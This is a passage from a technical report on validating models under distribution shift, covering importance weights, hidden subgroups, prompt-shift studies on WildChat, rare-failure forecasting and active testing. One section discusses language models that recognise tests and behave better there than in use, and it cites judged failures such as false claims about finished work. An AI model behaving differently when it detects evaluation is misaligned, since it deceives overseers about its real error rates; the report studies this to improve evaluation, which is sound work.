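More recent results show that models are not always weakest on rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of them, which weather services can run operationally, improved on a leading conventional system's probabilistic forecast score by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. These results do not contradict those of Sun and colleagues, because the newer study did not remove strong storms from the training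 data. The percentages also measure only improvement over another system, so the remaining error may still be large. But FourCastNet's failure without examples of strong cyclones does not show that every AI weather model fails on cyclones.

### Subgroups that the data do not record

Weather records include each storm's strength, so researchers could select the strong storms and test models on them separately. Medical imaging datasets may not record the important subgroup. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew attention to this problem, which they called hidden stratification. A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case, and a classifier can do well on the label as a whole while doing badly on one of them.

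In one well-known example, a classifier looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition and is visible in the image. The classifier did better on these patients than on those without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis would be more serious.

Suppose that 80% of the positive images in a validation set show a drain, and that the classifier detects 95% of these cases but only 60% of the others. Its overall detection rate is 88%. In an emergency department where only 10% of positive images show a drain, the rate would be 63.5%. If the records do not show who has a drain, the evaluator cannot reweight the results this way. Weighting by age and sex would help only if they were closely related to having a drain. Someone would have to look at the images to find the problem.

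Software can search for affected groups when the relevant variables are recorded. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that first tests whether performance has dropped unacceptably for any subgroup because the inputs changed or because outcomes now depend on them differently. If it has, the method tests whether changes in particular variables can explain the drop. Singh and colleagues report that, on real data, the method found interpretable subgroups and suggested targeted changes that reduced the loss of performance.

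Searching the recorded variables for groups with worse performance addresses a weakness of any average, including a weighted one. If performance falls by ten points for a tenth of patients and stays the same for the rest, the average falls by only one point. But the search would miss patients with drains unless some combination of the recorded variables happened to identify them.

### How to read a gap between plain and weighted scores

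The difference between the plain and weighted scores has a simple form. If the weights average 1 and $\bar\ell$ is the plain average loss,

$$\hat R_w-\bar\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

The gap is the covariance between weight and loss. A positive gap means the model tends to do worse on under-sampled inputs, and a negative one, as in Germany, means it tends to do better on them. A gap of zero means only that weight and loss are uncorrelated.

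#### Find the items responsible

For data divided into regions, each region's contribution to the gap is

$$(\text{deployment share}-\text{validation share})\times(\text{regional error}-\text{plain error})$$

In the photograph example from the start of the report, the plain error was 3.1% and the weighted error was 9.7%, a gap of 6.6 points. Daylight photographs (region A) contribute 0.3 points because these easy cases are less common in deployment. Dusk photographs contribute 1.1 points and night photographs 5.2. Most of the gap therefore comes from the ten night photographs, four of which the classifier got wrong, and someone can examine all ten in a few minutes.

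In the German study, the same calculation would show whether the lower weighted error came from a wide range of rural stations or from a few with very large weights. This is worth checking because the effective sample size is 63.

#### Vary the weights

The team can then estimate the weights another way, leave out one variable at a time, or limit the largest weights. If the gap changes sign under reasonable alternatives, the team cannot tell from the data whether the plain score is too high or too low.

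If region C's weight could be anywhere from 10 to 20 and the other weights stayed the same, the estimated deployment error would range from 7.7% to 11.7%. If the choice of weights were the only source of uncertainty, the team could be fairly confident that the plain score of 3.1% was too low, but not about the exact size of the error. The team should also remove individual items with large weights to see how much the result depends on each. Sets of weights based on the same features can all miss the same difference, as the satellite example shows, so close agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

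#### Check the labels and the inputs

A wrong label on a night photograph changes the weighted error by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for a daylight photograph. If two of the four apparent errors at night were labelling mistakes, the estimate would fall from 9.7% to 6.7%. The team should check all ten night labels, because rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the estimate but not raise it.

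Faulty inputs can also distort the weights. Suppose a timestamp bug makes some users' daylight photographs appear to have been taken at night. If this affected a third of the apparent night photographs, the true shares would be 65% in daylight, 25% at dusk and 10% at night, and the deployment error would be 7.8% instead of 9.7%.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes addressing this ambiguity by reproducing both the population change and the suspected data fault on older data with known labels, then measuring the effect on the model. In experiments on real data sets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and the benefit of repairing the data. In the photograph example, the repair might be correcting the time stamps, which would be much cheaper than retraining the model.

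Even careful weighting and labelling cannot show that the relation between input and correct output is the same in deployment. The West Virginia example would pass these checks. If the team has even a modest labelled sample from deployment, it can use the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to look for a change in that relation. Otherwise, it should say that the weighted score assumes covariate shift.

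#### Report the error for each slice

The unweighted and weighted scores can agree because large errors in different regions cancel out. Suppose a team validates another classifier on 1,000 photographs of three kinds. Night scenes are hard, and products photographed against a plain background are easy. Both are under-sampled.

| Kind of photograph | Validation items | Errors | Error rate | Share of deployment | Weight | Weighted errors |
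|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight scene | 800 | 80 | 10% | 50% | 0.625 | 50 |
| Night scene | 100 | 18 | 18% | 25% | 2.5 | 45 |
| Product on plain background | 100 | 2 | 2% | 25% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | | 100 |

The plain and weighted errors are both exactly 10%, because giving more weight to night scenes raises the estimate by 1.2 points and giving more weight to product photographs lowers it by the same amount. The classifier is nine times as likely to be wrong on a night scene as on a product photograph, but a classifier with a 10% error on every kind of photograph would have the same two scores.

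The agreement also depends on the mix of photographs. If night scenes rose to 40% of use and product photographs fell to 10%, the deployment error would be 12.4%. The team should therefore report each slice's error rate, confidence interval, number of validation items and share of deployment, so that others can calculate the error for their own mix.

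## Evidence from language models in use

The input to a language model is a prompt, which is the text a user types plus any earlier turns of the conversation. Like photographs, prompts have no natural coordinates, so an evaluator must choose how to represent them before calculating weights. Outside evaluators also usually lack a sample from the target distribution of deployment inputs, because companies that run language models keep their users' conversations private. Even a company's own sample goes out of date as new people start using the model and existing users find new uses for it.

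Much of the public evidence comes from one collection, WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations, about a million of them. People who accepted the offer may not be typical users, but the records include times and approximate locations, so researchers can compare prompts across periods and regions.

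### How prompts differ between users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to study what happens when a developer trains a model on one set of users and deploys it to others. They focused on instruction tuning, which is further training of a general language model on prompts paired with good responses. Their framework, LENS, sorts 479,000 opening prompts in English by time (12 consecutive periods), user group (eight, based on when people first appeared and how much they wrote) and place (nine, including California and Moscow).

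They made 192 pairings from these groups, in which the training prompts came from an earlier period, a different kind of user or a different place than the evaluation prompts. For each pairing, they trained one model on the mismatched prompts and a second, the oracle, on prompts from the evaluation group. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. They repeated the comparisons with three base models and got similar results.

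They also measured how much the two sets of prompts differed, mainly with MAUVE, which sorts the prompts' embeddings into clusters and compares how the two sets are spread over them. A value of 1 means the sets look the same, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap.

| Difference between training and evaluation prompts | MAUVE | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
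| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Earlier period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Other kind of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Other place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The mismatched models lost an average of 73% of their head-to-head comparisons, which the paper's abstract calls a large performance drop. But a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin, and this loss rate does not measure how often either model gave a bad answer.

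In the comparisons over time, the measured shift and the loss rate both rose as the training data got older. In the comparisons between places, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo did relatively well in California, where the prompts were unusually similar (a MAUVE of 0.54 and a loss rate of 77%). But the measure does not predict how loss rates compare across different kinds of shift. Prompts differed less between kinds of user than between periods, yet the loss rate between kinds of user was about twice as high.

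The design probably explains part of this. The oracle for each period was trained on all the data up to and including that period, so it shared much of its training data with the model it was compared with. In one example, a model trained on periods 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons with an oracle trained on periods 0 to 7. The oracles for users and places were trained only on data from their own group.

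A few heavy users may also have made those oracles look better than they were. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that high-volume users often sent the same template with small changes. They removed exact duplicates, but variants of one template could still appear in both the oracle's training data and the evaluation prompts. Two of the Pennsylvania prompts they print ask for scripts about American college sports and could easily have come from the same person. This overlap, like the earlier case of neighbouring video frames in both the training and test sets, would exaggerate how badly a model does with new users.

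All the loss rates also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Model judges can favour whichever answer comes first, for example, and Seegmiller and Preum do not report swapping the order of the answers or checking the verdicts against human ratings. If they used the same order in every comparison, the fairly even results over time make a strong preference for one position unlikely.

The size of the shift depends on how it is measured. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on one set of prompts predicts another set, was close to its value for random samples in most cases. By this measure, prompts from different kinds of user were slightly more alike than random samples. An evaluator who monitored only perplexity would conclude that hardly anything had changed. By MAUVE, however, prompts from different places overlap so little that reweighting one place's prompts to represent another's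 would probably leave a very small effective sample size.

### Predicting one code benchmark from another

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, applied importance weights directly to prompts. To predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark without writing tests for it, they reweighted the model's scores on an old one. They predicted scores on BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) from scores on a combination of HumanEval and seven related sets (992 tasks), and vice versa.

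They converted every prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers and trained a separate autoencoder on each benchmark's prompts. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, and theirs also estimates how probable each input is. The weight is the ratio of the two estimates. They clipped the largest tenth of the weights and used the self-normalised estimator.

For four CodeLlama models, predictions of CodeBLEU, a score that measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, were off by 1.1 percentage points on average and 1.9 at worst. Predictions of the share of tasks the smallest model solves at the first attempt were off by 2.2 and 2.1 points in the two directions. Errors were larger for other properties of the code, reaching 4.6 points for complexity and 10.7 for length.

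These errors are small, but the two benchmarks may have been easy to predict from each other. Shi and colleagues compared their method with several others, including linear regression, whose errors for the four models were −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and 0.9 points in one direction and the same figures with opposite signs in the other. This would happen if the regression simply returned the average score on the old benchmark. If so, the two benchmarks' averages differed by only about 1.7 points before weighting, and the weights reduced this to 1.1. The errors for tasks solved at the first attempt are also nearly equal and opposite, so the weights may have changed that estimate very little.

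The result also depends on the settings. With other limits on the weights, errors reached 5.3 points, and Shi and colleagues appear to have chosen the limit by comparing results on the same two benchmarks. When they replaced the autoencoders with mixtures of Gaussians, the average error was about 30 points. When they cut both benchmarks to 100 prompts, one error reached 17.3 points.

There are good reasons to doubt that success between benchmarks carries over to deployment. Shi and colleagues say that their two benchmarks cover largely consistent coding scenarios and that they have not tested very different scenarios or other programming languages. Benchmark tasks are complete requests written to be testable, whereas a user may paste in half a program, refer to something from an hour ago, or leave out what the program is for. If the old benchmark has no prompts like these, overlap fails.

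The definition of a correct answer can also change. Shi and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed scoring rule, but each benchmark has its own tests, and a strict set of tests fails programs that a lenient one would pass. The same prompt can then have a different expected loss in source and target, so the covariate shift assumption does not hold. In deployment, the user decides whether the program is good enough. The method is better suited to screening candidate benchmarks before paying people to write tests for them, a use that Shi and colleagues suggest.

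### Predicting production failures from public conversations

OpenAI has both public and private conversations, so it can check whether the public ones are a good substitute for the private ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe such a check in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's research blog. They took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked for 19 kinds of failure, such as invented facts, false claims about finished work and content that OpenAI does not allow. They compared the failure rates with those in roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model.

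The most common failures were about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. For 95% of the predictions, the production rate was within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the predicted rate. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, so a straight line would account for about 42% of the variation. Predictions from WildChat conversations had errors 1.86 times as large as predictions from OpenAI's own deployment data, a modest increase given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

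If a prediction can be off by a factor of 11 in either direction, a predicted rate of one failure in 10,000 conversations means the actual rate could be anything from about one in 110,000 to one in 900. A million conversations could include 9 failures or 1,100. This is accurate enough to separate failures that affect one conversation in 100 from those that affect one in 100,000, which helps developers decide which to work on first, but a predicted rate of one in 10,000 can't show that the actual rate is below a limit of one in 5,000.

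Comparisons between models are also rough. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by WildChat rate and by production rate. The average rank correlation over 18 kinds of failure was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Only GPT-5.1 Thinking had learned to call a search tool as if it were a calculator. Encouragingly, the old conversations produced this fault about as often as real use did, although the model that wrote the original responses did not have it.

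The predictions were worst for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, in which a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the others. They do not explain how this fits with 95% of all predictions being within a factor of 11, even though the six make up almost a third of the categories. Larger errors for agentic failures are what one would expect, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

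Long tasks are therefore an under-sampled region of WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll used the conversations without weights. OpenAI could help outside evaluators weight them, without releasing private text, by publishing a few totals, such as the share of conversations that involve tools or run beyond ten messages. Evaluators could then use raking to weight WildChat to match those totals. However, WildChat has very few long tasks with tools that could be given more weight.

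Outside evaluators usually cannot see a model's internal reasoning either, and the judge used that reasoning to detect some failures. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but predictions of concealed uncertainty became much less accurate.

OpenAI checked its own system in this study, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with production. The same kind of judge assessed both sets of responses, so if it tends to miss a certain failure, both rates would omit that failure and still agree. The result shows that WildChat gives roughly the rates that OpenAI's judge finds in production, which may differ from the rates a person would find.

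Sheahan and Carroll also had an OpenAI model judge responses by 15 models from four companies. They acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share a bias. For 11 of the models, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, a tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that tests models in artificial conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect common, ordinary failures. They had no production data to compare with for models from companies other than OpenAI.

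### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

If a failure occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If the failure is ten times rarer, the sample will probably contain none, yet the model would produce it about 3,000 times in a billion conversations.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a version of this problem in which the tester specifies the input distribution exactly. The tester can then choose a different distribution to sample from, one that over-samples the inputs most likely to fail, and correct for the difference with importance weights that are known rather than estimated. In validation, the evaluator has to use the distribution the data was already collected from.

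Suppose an output has a probability of one in ten million. A sample of 65,536 random inputs has less than a 1% chance of producing it. If the tester finds a source distribution in which the output occurs once in 100 inputs, about 655 of 65,536 inputs drawn from that distribution will produce it. If each of these has a weight of 0.00001, the weighted average comes to one in ten million, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. This is the favourable case for weighting described earlier, where losses are large and weights are small.

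Wu and Hilton tested the idea on very small language models, with one, two or four layers. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as random strings of English words, choosing each token (a word or part of a word) independently. They wanted to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token, when the true probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method roughly 65,536 inputs.

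Their two importance-sampling methods favour inputs that raise the model's score for the chosen token. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other considers whole inputs and samples from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$$

where $p$ is the specified distribution, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the chosen token, and $T$ controls how far $q$ moves away from $p$.

Two other methods extrapolate from ordinary random inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score. The other splits the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts are independent.

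To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio $r$ of the true to the estimated probability:

$$r-\ln r-1$$

It is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
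| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. Its loss of 1.48 is what a single estimate would get for being about four times too low or eleven times too high. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the methods' outputs before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator who does not know any true probabilities could not make this adjustment.

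Wu and Hilton acknowledge two limitations: real prompts are not strings of independent tokens, and serious failures usually involve more than one token of output. They also point out that importance sampling fails if the tester cannot find any input that produces the output, because the estimate is then zero whatever the true probability.

#### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may lead to an acceptable response 999 times and an unacceptable one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability $p$ of an unwanted response for every test prompt. This gives useful information about each prompt even if no unwanted response appears in the test.

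The next step is to forecast how large $p$ will be for the worst prompts in a much larger deployment. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, they assume that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

and fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed, which is $-(\ln n+b)/a$. The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

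Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a $p$ above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above 0.1%. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter of its value, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the assumed line, it falls by the same proportion each time $n$ grows tenfold, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a $p$ above 0.6%, and one in 100,000 a $p$ above 2.1%.

Many small probabilities can also add up. If prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing an unwanted response, the chance of at least one unwanted response among $n$ prompts is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. For 100,000 prompts, each with a probability of one in 100,000, this chance is 63%.

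Jones and colleagues tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some were far enough off to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases with the line-fitting method and 72% with the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

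Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so their method corrects for a test that is too small but not for one with the wrong mix of prompts, which importance weights address. They note that the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test, because the line used to forecast is fitted to only ten of them. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, whereas a billion-prompt deployment would be a million times as large as a 1,000-prompt test.

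Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, examine the straight-line assumption, which holds for some families of distributions, such as the exponential, but not for others, including the Gaussian. They show that even when the assumption is correct, fitting a line to the ten highest scores usually gives a forecast that is too high. This agrees with the pattern Jones and colleagues found.

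However, the forecast can be far too low if the test misses a rare group of high-risk prompts. Suppose such prompts make up one in 5,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted to them cannot show that a riskier group exists. Extrapolation is therefore no better than reweighting at detecting this under-sampled region.

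Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed several measures on WildChat conversations, including response length and a toxicity score. The shape of the tail varied widely between measures and sample sizes, so no single correction would suit all of them. They propose fine-tuning a model to make its failures easier to forecast. This reduced forecast errors in two small experiments, but it does not help an evaluator who has to assess a model without changing it.

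### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Under covariate shift, a model has the same expected loss on a given input in testing and in use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test violates this condition, and reweighting the test prompts cannot correct its score. Suppose a model gives bad responses to 2% of prompts of every kind when it detects a test, and to 10% when it does not. If it recognises every test prompt, its test error rate is 2% for every kind of prompt, so any weighted average is also 2%, while its error rate in use is 10%.

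The evaluator could instead treat the clue that reveals the test as part of the input. The relation between input and response might then be the same in testing and deployment, but overlap would fail because the clue appears in every test prompt and in no deployment prompt.

If the model recognised only 80% of the test prompts, the plain error would be 3.6%. An evaluator who could tell which prompts went unrecognised could estimate the deployment error from those alone. This would require reliable evidence of what the model had detected and unrecognised prompts that were otherwise typical.

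Sheahan and Carroll cite this problem as one reason to test models on real conversations, which look less like tests than invented prompts do. Their comparison with production is some evidence that the approach works, since very large differences in behaviour would have caused very large errors. But the predictions can be wrong by a factor of 11, so a model could fail several times as often in use as in the test and nobody would notice from these figures.

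Wu and Hilton suggest testing on an input distribution wide enough to give a nonzero probability to every prompt the model could receive in deployment. This guarantees overlap, so the tester can try to estimate the probability of a catastrophic response. Importance sampling would still have to find a prompt that the model treats as real use. Methods based on the model's internal states would not, so Wu and Hilton want to develop them further, although these methods did worse in their experiments.

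## New labels collected where data are sparse

The methods so far start from existing labels. A team that can pay for new labels can choose which inputs to label. In the photograph example, 300 new labels give a more precise estimate than reweighting the original 1,000.

### A random sample from deployment

The simplest approach is to draw inputs at random from deployment, find the correct answers and average the losses. More generally, the evaluator can draw any probability sample from deployment and use Horvitz and Thompson's unbiased estimator, which divides each loss by its input's chance of selection. The evaluator sets these chances, so doesn't have to estimate densities or weights. The method doesn't assume covariate shift either, because the correct answers come from deployment along with the inputs.

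Statisticians call this design-based inference. It treats the model's loss on each unit as a fixed number, so the only randomness is in which units are drawn. *Sampling for validation of maps*, a chapter of an online textbook by Dick Brus, recommends the approach because it requires no statistical model of how errors vary from place to place. The random test locations in the Amazon simulation by Wadoux and colleagues were a sample of this kind.

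Brus tested two maps of organic matter in the soil of three Chinese counties, one made by kriging and the other by a random forest, at 62 random points spread over eight geological zones. The mean squared errors were 89.3 and 93.8, each with a standard error of about 26. The 95% interval for the kriging map's root mean square error is therefore wide, from roughly 6 to 12 grams per kilogram. Even so, neither map appears to predict better than a single average value for the whole area. One zone contained only one test point, too few to calculate a variance, so Brus merged it with a similar zone.

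To draw a probability sample, an evaluator needs a list or a stream of the target's units. A mapmaker has the grid of map cells, and a company with a product in use can keep a random 1 in 1,000 inputs as they arrive. If some users do not let the company store their photographs, those photographs cannot be selected, and the company has to treat them as an unsampled region. Before release, the company has no stream to sample. The evaluator also needs correct labels at a price it can afford.

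### Dividing 300 labels among three regions

A simple random sample of 300 user photographs would contain about 45 from region C, the night photographs. In a stratified sample, the team chooses how many photographs to draw at random from each region, then averages the regional error rates, weighted by each region's share of deployment inputs. The estimate is unbiased however the team divides the labels, as long as every region gets at least one.

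The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, makes each region's number of labels proportional to its deployment share $W_g$ times the standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of its losses:

$$n_g=n\,\frac{W_g\,\sigma_g}{\sum_h W_h\,\sigma_h}$$

For an error rate $e$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which is 0.14 in A, 0.30 in B and 0.49 in C. Multiplying by the shares of 60%, 25% and 15% gives 0.084, 0.075 and 0.073, so the 300 labels divide into about 108, 97 and 95. The table compares this split with others, assuming the observed error rates are the true ones.

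| Labels | A | B | C | Standard error, deployment (points) | Standard error, region C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000, reweighted | 900 | 90 | 10 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| 300, simple random sample | about 180 | about 75 | about 45 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| 300, by deployment share | 180 | 75 | 45 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| 300, by share times standard deviation | 108 | 97 | 95 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 300, equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

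Evaluators also no longer have to worry about whether the ten original night photographs resemble the ones users take, because the new sample comes from users.

The Neyman split requires the team to know roughly what the error rate is in each region, but a bad guess only makes the estimate less precise. If the team expected an error rate of 10% at night instead of 40%, it would draw about 66 night photographs instead of 95, and the standard error would rise only from 1.34 to 1.38 percentage points.

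A small pilot sample can supply the guesses. Suppose the team labels 30 photographs from each region. About 55% of the time, it will find no errors in the daylight pilot, so the estimated standard deviation will be zero and daylight would get no further labels. Adding one error and one correct answer to each region's count avoids this. If the pilot finds 0, 3 and 12 errors, the adjusted rates lead to totals of about 120, 95 and 85 labels, and the standard error is still 1.3 points. Pooling the pilot with the later labels introduces a slight bias, because the pilot's results affect how many labels follow. For a strictly unbiased estimate, the team can leave the pilot out of the average, but the estimate will be less precise.

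If the team is confident that the original photographs resemble users' photographs within each region, it can keep them and collect no more daylight labels. Adding 112 labels for dusk and 188 for night would then reduce the standard error to 0.8 points.

### Picking the items most likely to be wrong

Active testing chooses individual inputs to label instead of regions. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) start with a large pool of unlabelled inputs and a surrogate model that estimates how likely each possible answer is to be correct. They use these estimates to calculate the evaluated model's expected loss on each input, then pick inputs with probability proportional to that loss.

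A plain average over the chosen items would overstate the error, since they are harder than usual. Kossen and colleagues correct for this with weights. Suppose the method was $c_m$ times as likely to pick the $m$th item as it would have been if every remaining item had had the same chance. The item's weight is then

$$v_m=1-\frac{N-M}{N-m}\Big(1-\frac{1}{c_m}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool and $M$ is the number of labels the team can afford. An item with an even chance has a $c_m$ of 1 and a weight of 1. In a large pool, an item with twice that chance gets a weight of about one half. These are importance weights again, but the evaluator knows them because it set the probabilities. A minimum probability for every item keeps them from becoming too large.

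If the surrogate predicted every loss perfectly, a single label would give the exact answer. Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But when they used a standard neural network, trained on only 250 images, as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling. A network predicts a small loss for the items it is confidently wrong about, which are the ones that matter most. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that test because it made different mistakes. The same problem could arise in under-sampled regions, where a surrogate trained on the same data may be confidently wrong on the same inputs as the model.

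Knowing which region is hard does not guarantee that active testing will help. Suppose the surrogate in the photograph example predicts only the regional error rates. Picking photographs in proportion to those rates puts 62% of the labels in C and 12% in A, so each daylight error gets a weight of nearly 5. The standard error for 300 labels is then 1.7 points, no better than for a simple random sample. Picking in proportion to the square root of the error rate would reduce it to 1.4 points. Active testing helps more when the surrogate can identify which individual photographs the classifier gets wrong, or when the loss is graded and the surrogate can predict it fairly closely.

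#### Extension to language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation for large models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead creates a fixed surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt. In the main tests, Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters served as surrogates for evaluating Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks. The estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random labelling, with a median reduction of 32%. The smaller model also worked as a surrogate for the larger one.

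An evaluator runs active testing only once, so they cannot see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues approximate this variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time, so the method is useful but slightly optimistic.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same weighting to models that write out an answer instead of choosing a label, but neither of the two versions they tried beat random sampling. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that the other model finds hard. The choice of error measure may also help explain why the results differ. Kossen, Berrada and their colleagues mostly report median squared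 errors, which are little affected by an occasional run spoiled by one heavily weighted item, whereas Liu and colleagues report means.

Liu and colleagues returned to stratified sampling. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and they sort the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of its answers varies. They use the agreement among the ten answers to estimate each stratum's standard deviation, and add a constant so that no stratum gets too few labels. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On one benchmark, it needed 144 labels instead of 200.

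In a further test, their method's mean squared error averaged 83.7% of that of random sampling with guessed standard deviations and 82.8% with the true ones. Chance affects differences this small (at 100 labels, the guesses did better than the theoretical optimum), but rough guesses evidently work well enough. The benchmarks all have answers that software can check. The strata group questions by their difficulty for a smaller model, so an under-sampled kind of prompt that this model answers consistently could end up in the stratum of easy questions.

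### Categories too rare for random sampling

If one image in 1,000 shows a certain species, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. Poms and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, address this case for classifiers that decide whether an image belongs to a rare category. They estimate the F1 score, which is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the members of the category that the classifier finds, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the members it misses. Images correctly left out don't enter the formula, so the score does not look good merely because the category is rare.

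The method is more likely to select informative images for labelling, and it corrects for this with importance weights. At the same time, it calibrates the classifier's scores so that each can serve as an estimate of the chance that an image belongs to the category. It is intended for use with fewer than 300 labels. On two large image collections, it matched the accuracy of competing methods with up to ten times fewer labels. With 100 labels, the variance of the estimated F1 score was as low as 0.005, which is a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a score of 0.80 would have a 95% margin of about ±0.14. This is enough to tell a good classifier from a poor one, but not to choose between two similar ones. The method also estimates its own variance from a single run.

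The number of category members a classifier misses is the hardest part of its F1 score to estimate. Suppose a pool of a million images contains 1,000 members of the category, and the classifier flags 700 of them along with 100 other images. Its F1 score is 0.78. The 300 missed members are among 999,200 unflagged images. If the team labeled 300 random unflagged images, it would have a 91% chance of finding no missed members, in which case the F1 score would appear to be 0.93. Choosing images by classifier score helps if the missed members score somewhat higher than the other unflagged images. If their scores are no different, choosing by score can't find them with few labels.

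### Many machine labels and a few human ones

An evaluator can often get a machine's verdict on every item, for example by asking a language model to judge whether another model's answer is right. Averaging these verdicts gives a precise estimate that may be badly biased. Prediction-powered inference, proposed by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a random subset of human labels to measure the machine's average mistake and subtract it. If $g_i$ is the loss according to the machine and $\ell_j$ the loss according to a person, the estimate is

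$$\hat R_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\ell_j-\lambda g_j\big)$$

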